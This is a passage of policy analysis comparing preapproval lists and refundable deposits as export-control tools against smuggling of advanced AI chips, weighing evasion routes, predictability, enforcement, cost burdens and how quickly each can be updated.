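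Preapproval depends on a country list, so buyers can avoid it by ordering from a country where no license is required. A front company that would fail vetting in Malaysia can place its order in Japan. A deposit would apply in Japan too, as long as Congress or BIS imposed it on every export of advanced chips. Smugglers would then have to forge inspections instead of finding new countries. Some might rent computing power instead of buying servers, and a deposit doesn't discourage renting.

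Preapproval is a bright-line rule for the seller, which can look up whether a data center is on the approved list, even though officials used judgment to write that list. The uncertainty falls on the applicant, which may wait months for four departments to agree. The size of a deposit is also easy to know in advance. Liability for later resales is the least predictable part of the package because the seller's cost depends on what strangers do with the chips, so an exemption for audited customers would help most there.

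Both designs make it easier for the government to prove a violation. An approved operator has to sign inventories and customer lists, and the committee can revoke its approval by majority vote without going to court. With a deposit, the buyer loses the money if the servers don't turn up, so the government may not need to prove intent. A criminal conviction would still require evidence that the violation was willful.

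Preapproval requires a large cloud company to do some paperwork and give up some privacy, but it saves the company from filing many separate license applications. It isn't worth the trouble for a university with ten servers. Deposits cost everyone money in proportion to what they buy, which is fairer, but lawful buyers must pay them even in places where there is almost no smuggling. BIS could ask for less from companies with years of clean inspections, although that would again favor established firms.

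The government could update some of these designs faster than others. Under preapproval, BIS can put new conditions in an approval letter without rewriting the regulations, so it could respond quickly to a new scheme at an approved site, but the conditions wouldn't bind a company that never applied. The government could raise deposits when the price of smuggled chips in China goes up, but only if the law creating the deposits allowed it to set the amount. Accrediting enough auditors would take longer, and until then the same few BIS officers would have to confirm that the servers were on site.
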